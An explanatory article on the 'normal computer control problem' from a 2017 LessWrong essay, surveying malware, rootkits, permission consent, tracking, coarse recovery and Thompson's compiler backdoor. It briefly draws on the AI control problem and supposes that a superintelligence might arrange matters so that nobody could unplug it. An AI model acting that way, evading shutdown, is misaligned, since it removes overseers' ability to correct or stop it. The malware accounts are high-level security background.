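# The normal computer control problem: keeping ordinary software from acting against its user's wishes

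## What the problem is and where it came from

The normal computer control problem is how to automatically stop a general-purpose computer from misbehaving when it holds a bad program, while its good behaviour continues. William Pearson named the problem in *Defining the normal computer control problem*, a short essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 April 2017. He offered it as an easier relative of the more famous problem of keeping a superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than any person) under human control. The essay drew one thread of comments and little discussion afterwards. Computer security researchers do not use Pearson's term, but they have spent some fifty years on methods for keeping programs from doing harm, and they developed most of the methods relevant to his problem.

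### A home computer and what runs on it

A program is a list of instructions for a computer to carry out. A general-purpose computer such as a laptop, unlike the chip in a washing machine, will carry out any program somebody loads onto it, including ones its manufacturer never imagined. The operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, is the software between the programs and the hardware. It divides the processor's time and the memory among the programs, and it manages the disk and the network connection, which programs can reach only through it. When a photo editor opens a picture, it sends the operating system a request with the picture's name. The operating system checks whether the person at the keyboard may open that file and, if so, returns the contents. Similarly, to send data over the network, a program requests a connection to an address and passes the data to the operating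 system.

A free program that converts word-processor files into PDFs might work well but also upload a copy of each document to its developers' server, with nothing on the screen to show this. This requires no break-in, because the converter must read a document to convert it and has an ordinary reason to go online, which is to check for updates. The operating system routinely grants both kinds of request. Together, they allow exfiltration, which means sending data out of a computer without its user's consent.

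People run programs like this because they have no practical way to check them. A program usually arrives as machine instructions that few owners could read, and a later update can replace those instructions. An owner can see only whether the documents come out properly, and in this case they do.

The example resembles real cases. In March 2025 the FBI's Denver office warned of a rise in scams that use free file converters. The tools will probably produce the file the user wants, according to Denver7's *FBI warns of rampant scam involving online file converter tools*, but the download can carry malware, software written to act against the person whose computer runs it. TechRadar's *Fake file converters are stealing info, pushing ransomware, FBI warns* reports that some of the tools also search the submitted documents for social security numbers, dates of birth and phone numbers. The FBI's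 first illustration was a website, where the victim at least knows that the document has left the machine. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a case closer to the imagined converter, in which the operators of a campaign called EvilAI create new, working applications and bundle hidden malware with them. Trinity Cyber's *Evil AI and TamperedChef* describes productivity apps from the same family that quietly send system information back to their operators, and notes that other researchers were still tracking the campaigns in May 2026.

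Even a careful owner would have had trouble with some of these. The Center for Internet Security's *Malicious Crystal PDF Converter Detected on SLTT Networks* examines Crystal PDF, a fake converter found on the machines of American state and local governments in October 2025. Its files carried valid digital signatures, which tie a program to a named company, and the issuer revoked them only later. Unlike the converter imagined here, Crystal PDF contains no code for handling PDFs and probably converts nothing. Anyone who found it could delete it and lose nothing, whereas deleting a working converter means losing a tool the owner uses.

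### Pearson's question

Pearson started from the AI control problem of how to keep a superintelligent AI from misbehaving catastrophically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make this problem widely known. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's ninth chapter, explains how Bostrom divides the problem into getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes, which is familiar from any workplace, and getting an AI to carry out its developer's wishes. Because good behaviour under observation proves little about a clever enough system, Bostrom considers ways to limit what the AI can do and to choose what it is motivated to do.

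Pearson quotes a one-sentence version of the control problem for superintelligence: what precautions can programmers take beforehand to "prevent the superintelligence from catastrophically misbehaving"? He then writes a counterpart for ordinary machines, asking what type of automated system could stop a normal general-purpose computer with "a malign program in it" from misbehaving and let it "carry on with its good behaviour".

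The two questions have similar wording but different requirements. The AI question concerns precautions taken before anything has gone wrong, while in Pearson's the bad program is already on the machine, so whatever was supposed to keep it out has failed. Pearson's also covers lesser trouble, not only catastrophe, and requires that the good behaviour continue, which the AI question does not. Switching off a superintelligence for good would satisfy the AI question as worded, since it would never misbehave again, but switching off a home computer for good would not satisfy Pearson's. Having a technician clean the computer by hand would not satisfy it either, because Pearson asks for an automated system. He grants that someone with enough expertise can repair a machine, but calls this "not ideal".

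The requirement that good behaviour continue came from biology. Pearson argues that genes somehow control brains, including the very flexible human one, and that the brain keeps running throughout, even when a person picks up a bad habit. He admits that nobody knows how genes do this, and claims only that "there is some control there". The argument is thin. It gives a reason to think that a complicated, adaptable system can stay roughly under control without being wiped, but it offers no design for a computer that would do the same. Pearson proposed training the machine by feedback, as one trains an animal.

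A week later, on 2 May 2017, he posted a follow-up, *Decomposing the normal computer control problem*.

### Three assumptions

Pearson lists three points on which his problem departs from the AI one, and each makes it easier to study.

He first assumes that the system holds many programs, some good and some bad. People who worry about a superintelligence usually picture one mind with one set of aims, to be trusted or distrusted as a whole. On the home computer, the browser and the photo editor are harmless, and a remedy that treats them like the converter is wrong. Something therefore has to sort the programs, which adds work, but the good programs and the operating system underneath them can be part of the solution.

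His second assumption is that the programs have no agency of their own, and "especially not super-intelligent agency". The converter uploads documents because its instructions include an upload step. It has no goal of getting the documents out, so if somebody blocks the upload, it will not find another route unless its authors provided one. The assumption does not cover the authors themselves, who can be as cunning as they like. That gap matters to the later question of whether any of this carries over to advanced AI.

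The last assumption is that minor misbehaviour is acceptable so long as it does not persist. This is the sharpest difference between Pearson's problem and the other control problem, where a single failure may leave no chance to recover. It also makes experiments possible, because one can build a control system, let it fail, and see whether it recovers. How useful the assumption is depends on the kind of harm. A photo editor that freezes twice and then stops freezing does little harm, but the first leak can do most of the damage. If the converter uploads one tax return, that return stays on someone else's server even if the converter never uploads anything again. Pearson does not say where "minor" ends.

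### Pulling the plug

The first objection to the essay was that people already control their computers. One commenter pointed out that these machines are all corrigible, meaning that the people in charge of them can correct them: "We can pull the plug or smash it with a sledgehammer." Pearson agreed and promised to amend the text to say that he meant something subtler than wiping or smashing hard disks and starting again.

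The rest of the subject depends on a distinction in that reply between coarse and subtle control. Coarse control means stopping, wiping or replacing the whole machine. With subtle control, a user can prevent or end one unwanted behaviour while everything else keeps running. The owner of the home computer has coarse control from the day of purchase. Reinstalling everything will remove the converter, but it will also erase the photo editor's settings and the browser's saved passwords, and it will take an afternoon. Subtle control would mean stopping the uploads while the photo editor, the browser and, ideally, document conversion kept working.

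The word "ideally" leaves Pearson's definition ambiguous. At one point he describes the task as "just weeding out the bad programs", which would only require deleting the converter and sparing the rest. Elsewhere he gives the example of a horse that walks into an electric fence on its way to an apple and afterwards stops walking in that direction. The horse loses one behaviour but presumably still likes apples. By that standard, the converter should stop uploading but keep converting. This is much harder to achieve, because something has to distinguish a single program's useful actions from its harmful ones, but most owners would prefer it for a tool they rely on.

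Bostrom's book drew similar replies. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug on an AI by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Unplugging a home computer certainly works, and the complaint is that it stops everything else on the machine too, whereas a superintelligence might have arranged matters so that nobody could or would unplug it. Another commenter under Pearson's essay asked whether anyone could take a sledgehammer to a government surveillance centre. The jibe has a point, since only people who can reach a machine have even coarse control over it.

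### Bumping into desks and leaking data

Pearson also distinguished between easier and harder parts of the problem, in reply to a commenter who suspected that nobody could solve it completely without making the computer generally intelligent. He answered that malware that makes a machine bump into desks is probably easier to stop than malware that exfiltrates sensitive data, and he favoured a gradual progression. He did not say why, but a collision is easier to detect. The owner sees it, or a cheap sensor registers it, and there is something to correct. During a leak, the documents still convert and the machine runs at its usual speed, so the user sees nothing to object to.

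Whether a fault is visible or hidden is a separate question from whether the remedy is coarse or subtle. When the photo editor starts to freeze, the owner can see the fault and choose between restarting the whole computer and going back to last month's version of the editor. When the converter uploads a contract, the fault is hidden, and the owner uses neither kind of remedy because both require somebody to notice the fault first. Methods that learn from the owner's complaints, including the one Pearson preferred, have the same limitation. Methods that prevent uploads in advance or watch the network on the owner's behalf avoid it.

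### The hammer objection

A more mocking commenter denied that computers posed any special problem, arguing that people cannot control anything very well. The commenter pointed out that hammers bend nails, dent surfaces and hit fingers, and suggested solving the "hammer control problem" first. The challenge is fair, because every tool sometimes fails to do what its user wants. If that is all Pearson means, he has only renamed a familiar problem.

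Another commenter took the joke literally and replied that engineers have mostly solved the hammer control problem, at least in a restricted domain, because computer-controlled machines can assemble an entire car without mistakes. The objector answered that factories still have busy quality-control departments, and that repeating a fixed set of movements falls far short of controlling a tool in general, where the nails, materials and space to swing vary. The defender then described a modern milling machine. It probes the raw part to locate it exactly, measures it again after the rough cut so that the finishing pass can allow for temperature changes, checks its cutting tools for wear, replaces a broken one with a spare, and rejects a finished part that is out of tolerance. The defender conceded that such equipment is expensive and lets some defects through, but said that Pearson's problem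 also permits some defects "provided things don't completely fall apart".

They also disagreed about what the problem includes. The objector brought up Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The defender considered this out of scope, because a useful "hammer control problem" must exclude the entire computer control problem, much as Pearson excludes superintelligence from his. The objector replied that the Iranians had probably also considered malware outside the scope of running centrifuges.

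The defender has the stronger argument about nails, but it does not extend to the home computer. A milling machine can correct itself because somebody has supplied a drawing with dimensions and tolerances, so every error is a measurable difference between two numbers. No such drawing exists for a computer on which a family edits photographs, pays bills and installs whatever looks useful. When the photo editor uploads pictures to an online album, it is doing what its user asked, yet an upload by the converter may look the same by any measurement. The hammer also doesn't carry out anyone else's intentions. When it bends a nail, the fault lies in the swing or the steel, whereas the converter uploads documents because its developers wanted them. Pearson's problem is therefore narrower than the general unreliability of tools, since it concerns machines that run other people's instructions with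 no agreed specification of what counts as correct.

### Trying the definition on three cases

Malware clearly fits the definition. The converter is a malicious program on a machine where the other programs are good. It has no agency, and the owner wants it to stop while the others keep running.

Buggy updates fit the definition less neatly. Pearson names them among the troubles he has in mind, but his question mentions only "a malign program", and a bug involves no ill will. "Bad" therefore has to mean bad in effect, whatever the author intended. Even this may be too simple, because two pieces of code can cause harm together when neither is bad by itself. One commenter gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed new code while one of its servers still had an old routine called Power Peg. The new code set a certain flag during routine trading, and Power Peg treated the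 same flag as a signal to buy and sell shares in bulk. The firm stopped the routine after 45 minutes. By then, in the commenter's account, it had placed millions of inadvisable orders and nearly bankrupted the company. The definition still works if it describes the computer's misbehaviour, with a "malign program" as the most common cause. The case also shows that coarse control can be of little help when the harm happens faster than someone can stop the program.

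Suppose, finally, that the maker of the photo editor adds a feature that reports which pictures the user opens, so that the company can advertise printing services. The feature works as designed. The company announced it somewhere in its terms, and some customers may like the offers, but the owner of this computer does not want it. Pearson never mentions such cases, but he complains that people cannot easily keep their computers "doing what we want", and by that standard the feature is misbehaviour. The company would say that the computer is working correctly and that an automated system that removed the feature would be at fault.

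The lack of a standard for judging software came up when a commenter suggested to Pearson that antivirus firms had already done much of the work. Pearson replied that, as far as he knew, most malware detection looked for signatures, or telltale patterns in program files, and ignored how programs behave. He added that a detector that judged programs by their behaviour would need "some idea of what the user wants" from the machine.

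## Whose wishes count, and how a computer could know them

Pearson's *Defining the normal computer control problem* mentions "what the user wants" but does not say what should happen when people disagree about a computer. On many machines, several parties have wishes about the software. Any two of them can come into conflict, and what one calls misbehaviour may be what another intended. The user is the person at the keyboard. The owner is whoever the machine belongs to, usually the employer in the case of a work laptop. The maker wrote a particular program, and the platform company, such as Google, Apple or Microsoft, supplies the operating system and can restrict what runs on it.

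| Who disagrees | An example |
|---|---|
| User and owner | An employer records what its staff type, and an employee wants the recording software gone. |
| User and maker | A photo editor reports which pictures its user opens, and the user does not want it to. |
| User and platform company | Someone wants to install a friend's app, and the phone blocks it because the platform company does not know the friend. |
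| Owner and maker | A firm wants to keep the old version of its accounting program, and the maker forces an update. |
| Owner and platform company | A clinic wants patient records to stay on its own machines, and the operating system copies them to the platform company's servers by default. |
| Maker and platform company | A developer wants to give an app directly to customers, and the platform company insists on registering the developer first. |

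Ownership settles some of these disputes. If an automatic controller removed the recording software because an employee disliked it, the employer could fairly call the controller malware. Ownership is much less help in disputes between an owner and the companies that supply the software, because those companies can change what the machine does through updates long after the sale. Pearson complained on behalf of people who both own and use their computers, and the wishes that conflict with theirs come mostly from makers and platform companies.

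### Sony's hidden copy protection

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that carried a copy-protection program called XCP. When a customer put one of these CDs into a Windows computer and accepted the licence agreement, an installer added software that limited how many times the computer could copy the disc. It also added a rootkit, which is software that hides files or running programs from the operating system's own listings. Whenever a program listed the files in a folder, the rootkit left out every file whose name began with `$sys$`, which hid the copy protection from the customer.

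Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found the hidden files on his own computer and described them on his blog on 31 October 2005. The licence stated that the disc would install software, but not that the software would hide itself or that it had no uninstaller. When he removed it by hand, his CD drive stopped working. Within two weeks, malware authors were starting their file names with `$sys$`, so XCP hid those files too.

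Sony BMG had a legitimate interest in preventing illegal copies, and its customers had clicked to accept the software. Sony BMG executive Thomas Hesse argued on American public radio that most people did not know what a rootkit was, so they had no reason to care about one. That argument treats not knowing about a feature as accepting it. When customers found out, they objected so strongly that Sony BMG recalled the discs within weeks, and it later settled several lawsuits. MediaMax, the copy protection on other Sony BMG discs, installed files before the agreement appeared and left them there even if the customer declined, as J. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten reported in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006).

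### Who decides what an Android phone may run

Android has long let people sideload apps, or install them from outside the official store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity with the company, wherever they distributed their apps. The rule was to apply from September 2026 to any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, and to the rest of the world from 2027 (Google, 2025).

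The rule took effect in the four countries on 30 September 2026, but only for participating app stores, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. In January 2027 Google will begin extending it to every country, starting with apps from seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and expanding over several months to apps from every source.

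Google presents the rule as protection for users. Its *Android developer verification* (2026) cites an internal analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and argues that verification will stop malicious developers from using anonymity to do repeated harm. The figure shows where malware comes from, but not whether identity checks would reduce it. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, replies that malware authors can register too, and that Google's own scanner already checks apps regardless of who wrote them. The fake converter Crystal PDF gives this reply some support, since it carried valid signatures that tied it to a named company. Still, returning after a ban is harder for a developer who needs a new verified identity each time than for one who needs only a new email address.

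The campaign's more basic objection is that a company should not decide what people may run on a device after selling it to them. A petition against the rule had more than 318,500 signatures when Cybernews published *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*. Jacobs reports in *Android won't kill sideloading after all* that Google had already responded to earlier criticism by promising an "advanced flow" for experienced users who want unregistered apps.

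*Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps for allowing unregistered apps. The owner turns on a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the device again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. The owner then restarts the phone, waits 24 hours, and returns to the setting to allow the apps for seven days or indefinitely. Developers can also load an app from a computer with the ADB tool. The campaign's slogan of "no opt-out" is therefore wrong, and its own page describes the opt-out at length. Its stronger objection is that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without an operating system update or the owner's consent, so the owner can overrule Google only as long as Google allows it.

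Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. Pogorelec remarks that the remainder is small "unless the app is yours". A rule that suits nearly every installation can still get in the way of a user who knows which unregistered app she wants and why.

### Asking, agreeing and objecting

According to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*, the restart in Google's opt-out is meant to cut off a scammer who is on the phone to the victim or controlling the device remotely, and the day's wait gives the victim time to reconsider. Google in effect treats a tap under pressure as poor evidence of what the owner wants, and the same choice a day later as better evidence.

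Even with no scammer involved, a click can be poor evidence of what a user wants. Someone who installs a torch app wants light. They may also have agreed to let the app read their location, perhaps because it would not install otherwise. They would probably object if they learned that the app's maker was selling their location to advertisers.

Users often agree to software's requests without reading or understanding them. In 2012, Android still displayed a list of permissions before each installation, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel. A permission is an action that the system lets a program take directly, such as reading the contacts or using the camera. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and studied another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention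 to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the lists existed. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

Android replaced the lists in 2015 with prompts that appear while an app is running, often when it first needs something. Bingyu Shen and colleagues studied these prompts in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), using the actual settings of 4,636 Android users, 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people. Only 6.1% of users could use the information the phone gave them to work out accurately what a group of permissions covered. The two studies used different tests, so the rise from 3% to 6.1% does not measure progress. Better timing does not seem to have solved the problem of comprehension.

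In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues studied what people would object to if they knew what their apps did. They gave 36 people phones that recorded how apps used their permissions. After a week, they showed each person examples and asked which ones they would have blocked. At least 80% would have blocked something, and the participants wanted to block more than a third of the requests overall. Those phones still used the all-or-nothing lists, so the participants had formally agreed to everything they now objected to.

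### Granting access by choosing a file

A system could infer the user's wishes from what they were already doing instead of asking a separate question. Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). On a traditional desktop, a photo editor can open any file that its user can open, which security researchers call ambient authority. In Roesner's design, the editor starts with no access to the user's files. When the user clicks "Open", the operating system draws the window that lists the files, and the editor can't read that window's contents or simulate clicks in it. When the user picks a picture, the operating system gives the editor access to that picture alone.

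The same idea works for devices. The operating system supplies a camera button, which Roesner and colleagues call an access control gadget, and an app's developer places it in the app's window. When the user presses it, the app can use the camera. The operating system has to make sure the press is genuine, or a game could make the button transparent, lay it over "Play" and collect photographs of everyone who starts a round. To prevent this, the operating system controls how the button looks, checks that nothing covers or disguises it, and ignores clicks that come from software.

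Nobody has to read a warning here, because users grant access by the same act that shows what they want. Web browsers already handle uploads in much this way. A page receives the file its visitor selects and cannot browse the rest of the disk. The approach suits programs that respond to visible acts, but not a backup program, which needs some kind of standing access because it has to read thousands of files while its user sleeps. The approach also controls only what a program receives. When a user chooses a picture for the photo editor, the operating system can't tell from that choice where the editor may send the picture.

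### Local Mess

In June 2025 researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian search company Yandex had been linking people's web browsing on Android to their identities, a practice the researchers named Local Mess. Meta had done it since September 2024 and Yandex since 2017, according to Daring Fireball's *Meta and Yandex Have Both Been De-Anonymizing Android Users* (2025). Vlummens, Girish and colleagues explain in *Bridges to Self* (2026) that browsers and phone operating systems normally keep websites and apps apart, and that the two companies had found a way around this separation.

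The route ran through localhost, the address a device uses to send network traffic to itself. *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android* (Girish, Acar and colleagues, 2025) points out that Android apps can listen there without any permission. Even a user who read every permission screen would therefore have found no warning.

Suppose someone logged in to the Facebook app and later used the phone's browser to read about an illness on a site that included Meta's tracking script. The browser held a cookie, a small label that let the script recognise the browser on later visits but did not contain the reader's name. The script sent this label through localhost to the Facebook app. According to IMDEA Networks, the research institute that co-led the work, the app then linked the label to the logged-in account and sent the result to Meta's servers. Code in Yandex's apps also collected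 tracking data from the browser, but it combined the data with identifiers such as the phone's advertising ID and sent the resulting profile back to the Yandex script on the web page.

Vlummens and colleagues report that the technique worked even when people had tried to avoid tracking by clearing cookies, browsing privately, resetting their advertising ID or using a VPN, which hides a phone's network address. It also crossed the barrier between Android's work and personal profiles, so it could go against an employer's wishes as well as an employee's. On some sites, the scripts contacted the apps before visitors had accepted the cookie banner.

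None of this was malware in the usual sense. Facebook's app was genuine, came from a company everyone could identify, and did what people had installed it to do, so Google's verification rule would have let it through. But people who open a private window show, about as plainly as ordinary software permits, that they do not want anyone to attach their name to what they read. The app did not take account of that choice, although the browser did.

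The companies backed down after the disclosure, and Android Authority (2025) carried a company statement promising to remove the feature "having reviewed the concerns". Browser developers responded with patches and a new permission, Local Network Access, which requires a website to get the user's approval before reaching localhost or other devices on the local network. Vlummens and colleagues found two more ways around these protections. The new prompt also has the old weakness, since few people who see it will know what a local network address is or why a news site might want one.

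### What the converter's owner wants

The owner of the home computer asks the converter for a PDF of one document. Suppose that when she installed the converter, she clicked "agree" on several pages of terms that allowed the developers to "process submitted content to improve the service". A controller that relied on her click would let the uploads continue. One that permitted only what she had asked for would stop the uploads, but also the check for updates, which she never requested and would not mind. One that blocked only what she would object to if she knew about it would get both cases right. But she does not know about the uploads, so nothing she does on the computer will reveal her objection.

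User-driven access control would protect her data, except for the documents she converts. The converter could no longer read her photographs or saved passwords, but it would still receive each contract she chose and could upload it. On a work laptop, her choice might also be the wrong evidence of what the converter should be allowed to do, because her employer cares a great deal who sees a client's contract, even if she doesn't.

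An automatic controller cannot consult the owner's informed wishes directly, so it has to use a stand-in, which can be wrong. A register of verified developers shows who wrote a program but not what it does. A list of suspicious behaviours, which some malware detectors use, is based on its makers' guess about what most people would object to. Pearson hoped to use the owner's approval as a training signal. This would correct a controller that blocked an update the owner wanted, but not one that missed an upload the owner didn't know about.

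Software can also predict her choices. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera et al., 2017), a field study of 131 Android users, describes a system that predicted their decisions about permission requests with 96.8% accuracy. It made about a quarter as many errors as the standard method of asking once and reusing the answer. But the system was trained to predict what people decide when a prompt appears, and many of them misunderstand the prompt, so it can predict their answers accurately and still reproduce their misunderstandings.

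## Coarse control: stopping, wiping and reinstalling

Switching off a computer stops everything on it, so nobody has to work out first which programs the owner would object to. The three common forms of coarse control are powering off, restoring a backup and reinstalling, and each removes something different.

Powering off halts the processor and empties the working memory but leaves the disk as it was. Malware that exists only in memory disappears, but the converter is a file on the disk, so it will upload documents again after the next start. Restoring a backup replaces the current files with copies from an earlier date, which undoes every change since then, wanted or not. This works only if the copies predate the problem. An owner who installed the converter in January and has backups only from March onwards will restore the converter too. Reinstalling goes further, because the owner erases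 the disk, installs a fresh copy of the operating system, and then puts back her programs and documents one by one.

Security teams often prefer to rebuild an infected machine rather than delete only the malware they found. An intruder who controlled the machine could have altered any file on it, including the tools used to inspect it. In a recent case, intruders exploited flaws in Cisco's software to install a backdoor (a hidden way in) called FIRESTARTER on Cisco firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of an organisation's network. Cisco's patches closed the flaws but left the backdoor in place, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned that intruders could return without using the flaws again. The news site CyberScoop reports that a normal restart did not remove the backdoor, although disconnecting the power did. Cisco's researchers, Cisco Talos, say that overwriting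 the software with a fresh copy removes it from every affected device. For some devices they also give a narrower fix, which is to end one process before restarting. They could offer that fix only because they had studied this malware closely, which a rebuild does not require.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A rebuild does little good if most of the harm happens before it starts. Knight Capital, a trading firm that a commenter mentioned under Pearson's essay, is a good example, though the commenter's version needs correcting. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

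Knight's program SMARS filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The old routine, Power Peg, had once done some of this work, and it stopped when a running count of the shares traded reached the size of the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

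In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated the old routine. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. On 1 August, flagged customer orders reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer detected when the customer orders had been filled.

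The commenter described Power Peg as old code that treated the flag as a signal to trade in bulk. According to the SEC, it was an ordinary order-filling routine that had lost its means of stopping. Because Power Peg had been defective for seven years, Knight is a weaker example than it first seemed of two harmless pieces of code causing harm together.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions that it had not meant to take on, and lost more than $460 million on them. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute, but the pace of trading varied and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions.

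Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened but could not tell where they came from, so the technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is usually a safe response to a bad update, but this previous version contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began making the same mistake as the eighth.

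Knight could have stopped much sooner. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the firm could have disconnected SMARS from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted a system that normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but the SEC did not say in its order whether anyone hesitated for that reason.

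An automatic stop could have acted faster than the staff. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group's systems automatically shut down certain strategies that exceeded their limits. Coarse control can therefore be automatic, as Pearson's definition requires, if the harm appears as a number that a computer can compare with a limit. Such a limit would not catch a program that uploads a contract to a stranger's server, because the upload does not change any balance on the owner's computer.

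### Data that has already left

Even an immediate shutdown cannot recall a document that the converter has already uploaded. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Butler Lampson counts backups among the ways of undoing damage, and notes that recovery helps with integrity (nobody has improperly changed the information) and availability (people can get at it when they need it), but not with secrecy. A backup can restore the first two because a copy of a good file is as useful as the original. After a leak, the harm comes from the extra copy, which is on a machine the owner does not control.

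She can make some leaked data worthless by changing a password or cancelling a bank card, but she cannot change her date of birth or medical history. Lampson also points out that victims of an undetected attack do not know to take such steps, and that the attacker can repeat the attack.

Wiping the machine can make this worse by destroying the evidence of what data left it. Powering off erases the contents of memory and reinstalling erases the logs, so an owner who reinstalls in a hurry may never find out which documents she should worry about. CISA's material on the Cisco attacks includes instructions for making core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory that investigators can examine.

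### What it costs to bring machines back

After a shutdown, somebody has to get the good programs running again. An accidental example came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update caused Falcon to read memory outside its permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike began sending the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all those running Windows, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024).

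The withdrawal protected computers that came online later, but did not fix those that had already crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* explains that each one needed a manual restart in safe mode, which loads only essential software, so that someone could delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of the company's Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) were online by the afternoon of 24 July in California, nearly six days after the update, and about 99% by 29 July, nearly eleven days after it. These percentages overstate the recovery because they include computers that never crashed.

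Nobody had chosen to shut these machines down, but the episode gives some idea of how much work it takes to restart millions of them by hand. Reinstalling would probably have taken longer, because people would have had to put back all the programs and documents that were left in place when they deleted the one file. The cause of the crash also matters for Pearson's problem, because Falcon is itself an automatic system for protecting computers, and any automatic controller with enough power to stop a machine can stop it by mistake.

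### Malware in the firmware

A reinstall may also fail to remove a fault in the firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into a device. On a laptop, firmware starts the operating system. On a cheap tablet or television box, the word often means the whole system the device came with. A factory reset erases the owner's apps and data and returns the device to the manufacturer's software, including any malware in it.

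*Malware can be hidden in a device* (2025), a warning from Finland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, describes this happening on Android televisions and TV boxes. In the worst cases the malware was in write-protected firmware, where neither an ordinary update nor a factory reset could remove it. If the manufacturer offers no fix, the centre tells owners to disconnect the device and take it to an electronic-waste collection point.

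Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* (2026) covers a similar discovery by the security company Kaspersky. The malware, called Keenadu, loads a copy of itself into every app the user opens. Kaspersky checked the public firmware for one tablet, the Alldocube iPlay 50 mini Pro, and found Keenadu in every version, including those released after the maker had acknowledged reports of malware, so each update reinstalled it. The Record's *New backdoor found in Android tablets* reports the researchers' advice to install clean firmware from a trusted source or, in some cases, replace the tablet.

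One defence is secure boot, in which a device checks the digital signature on its earliest software before running it. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes malware that survived restarts and firmware upgrades on older Cisco firewalls without secure boot, which newer models have. But checking signatures would not have exposed Keenadu, because the infected files all had valid ones. Kaspersky concluded that the malware had very probably entered the firmware while it was being built, before it was signed.

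### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) described a more extreme attack on the process of building software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Programmers commonly use the current version of a compiler to compile the next one.

Thompson began with a harmless example of what this makes possible. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. Whoever first adds `\v` to the compiler has to put the number 11 in its source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number in the source with `\v`, because the compiler they just built translates `\v` as 11. The number is then nowhere in the source, but every new version of the compiler still contains it.

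Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password of his as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted the change, so he added another, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source. After that, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. Bruce Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, adds that the victim of Thompson's experiment did not notice even after inspecting the machine instructions, because the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

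If a software company unknowingly uses such a compiler, its official downloads contain the backdoor, and an owner who erases her disk and reinstalls from those downloads also reinstalls the backdoor. Compiling everything from source with the same compiler does not help. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and warned that flaws at lower levels, such as in the instructions built into a processor, would be even harder to detect.

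### Checking a compiler with another compiler

David A. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. Call the suspect compiler `A`, its source code `s`, and an unrelated compiler `T`. Write `c(s, X)` for the program that results from compiling `s` with compiler `X`. In the simple case, where `A`'s makers used it to compile itself, the test is whether

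`c(s, c(s, T)) = A`

The inner step, `c(s, T)`, uses the unrelated compiler to build a new copy of the suspect one. This copy should behave as the source specifies, but its machine instructions will differ from `A`'s, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. The outer step compiles the source again with the new copy. If `A` does only what its source specifies, it and the new copy translate programs in the same way, so the final result should match `A` bit for bit. Thompson's compiler would fail this comparison, because it contains instructions that are not in the source and that the unrelated compiler should not have added.

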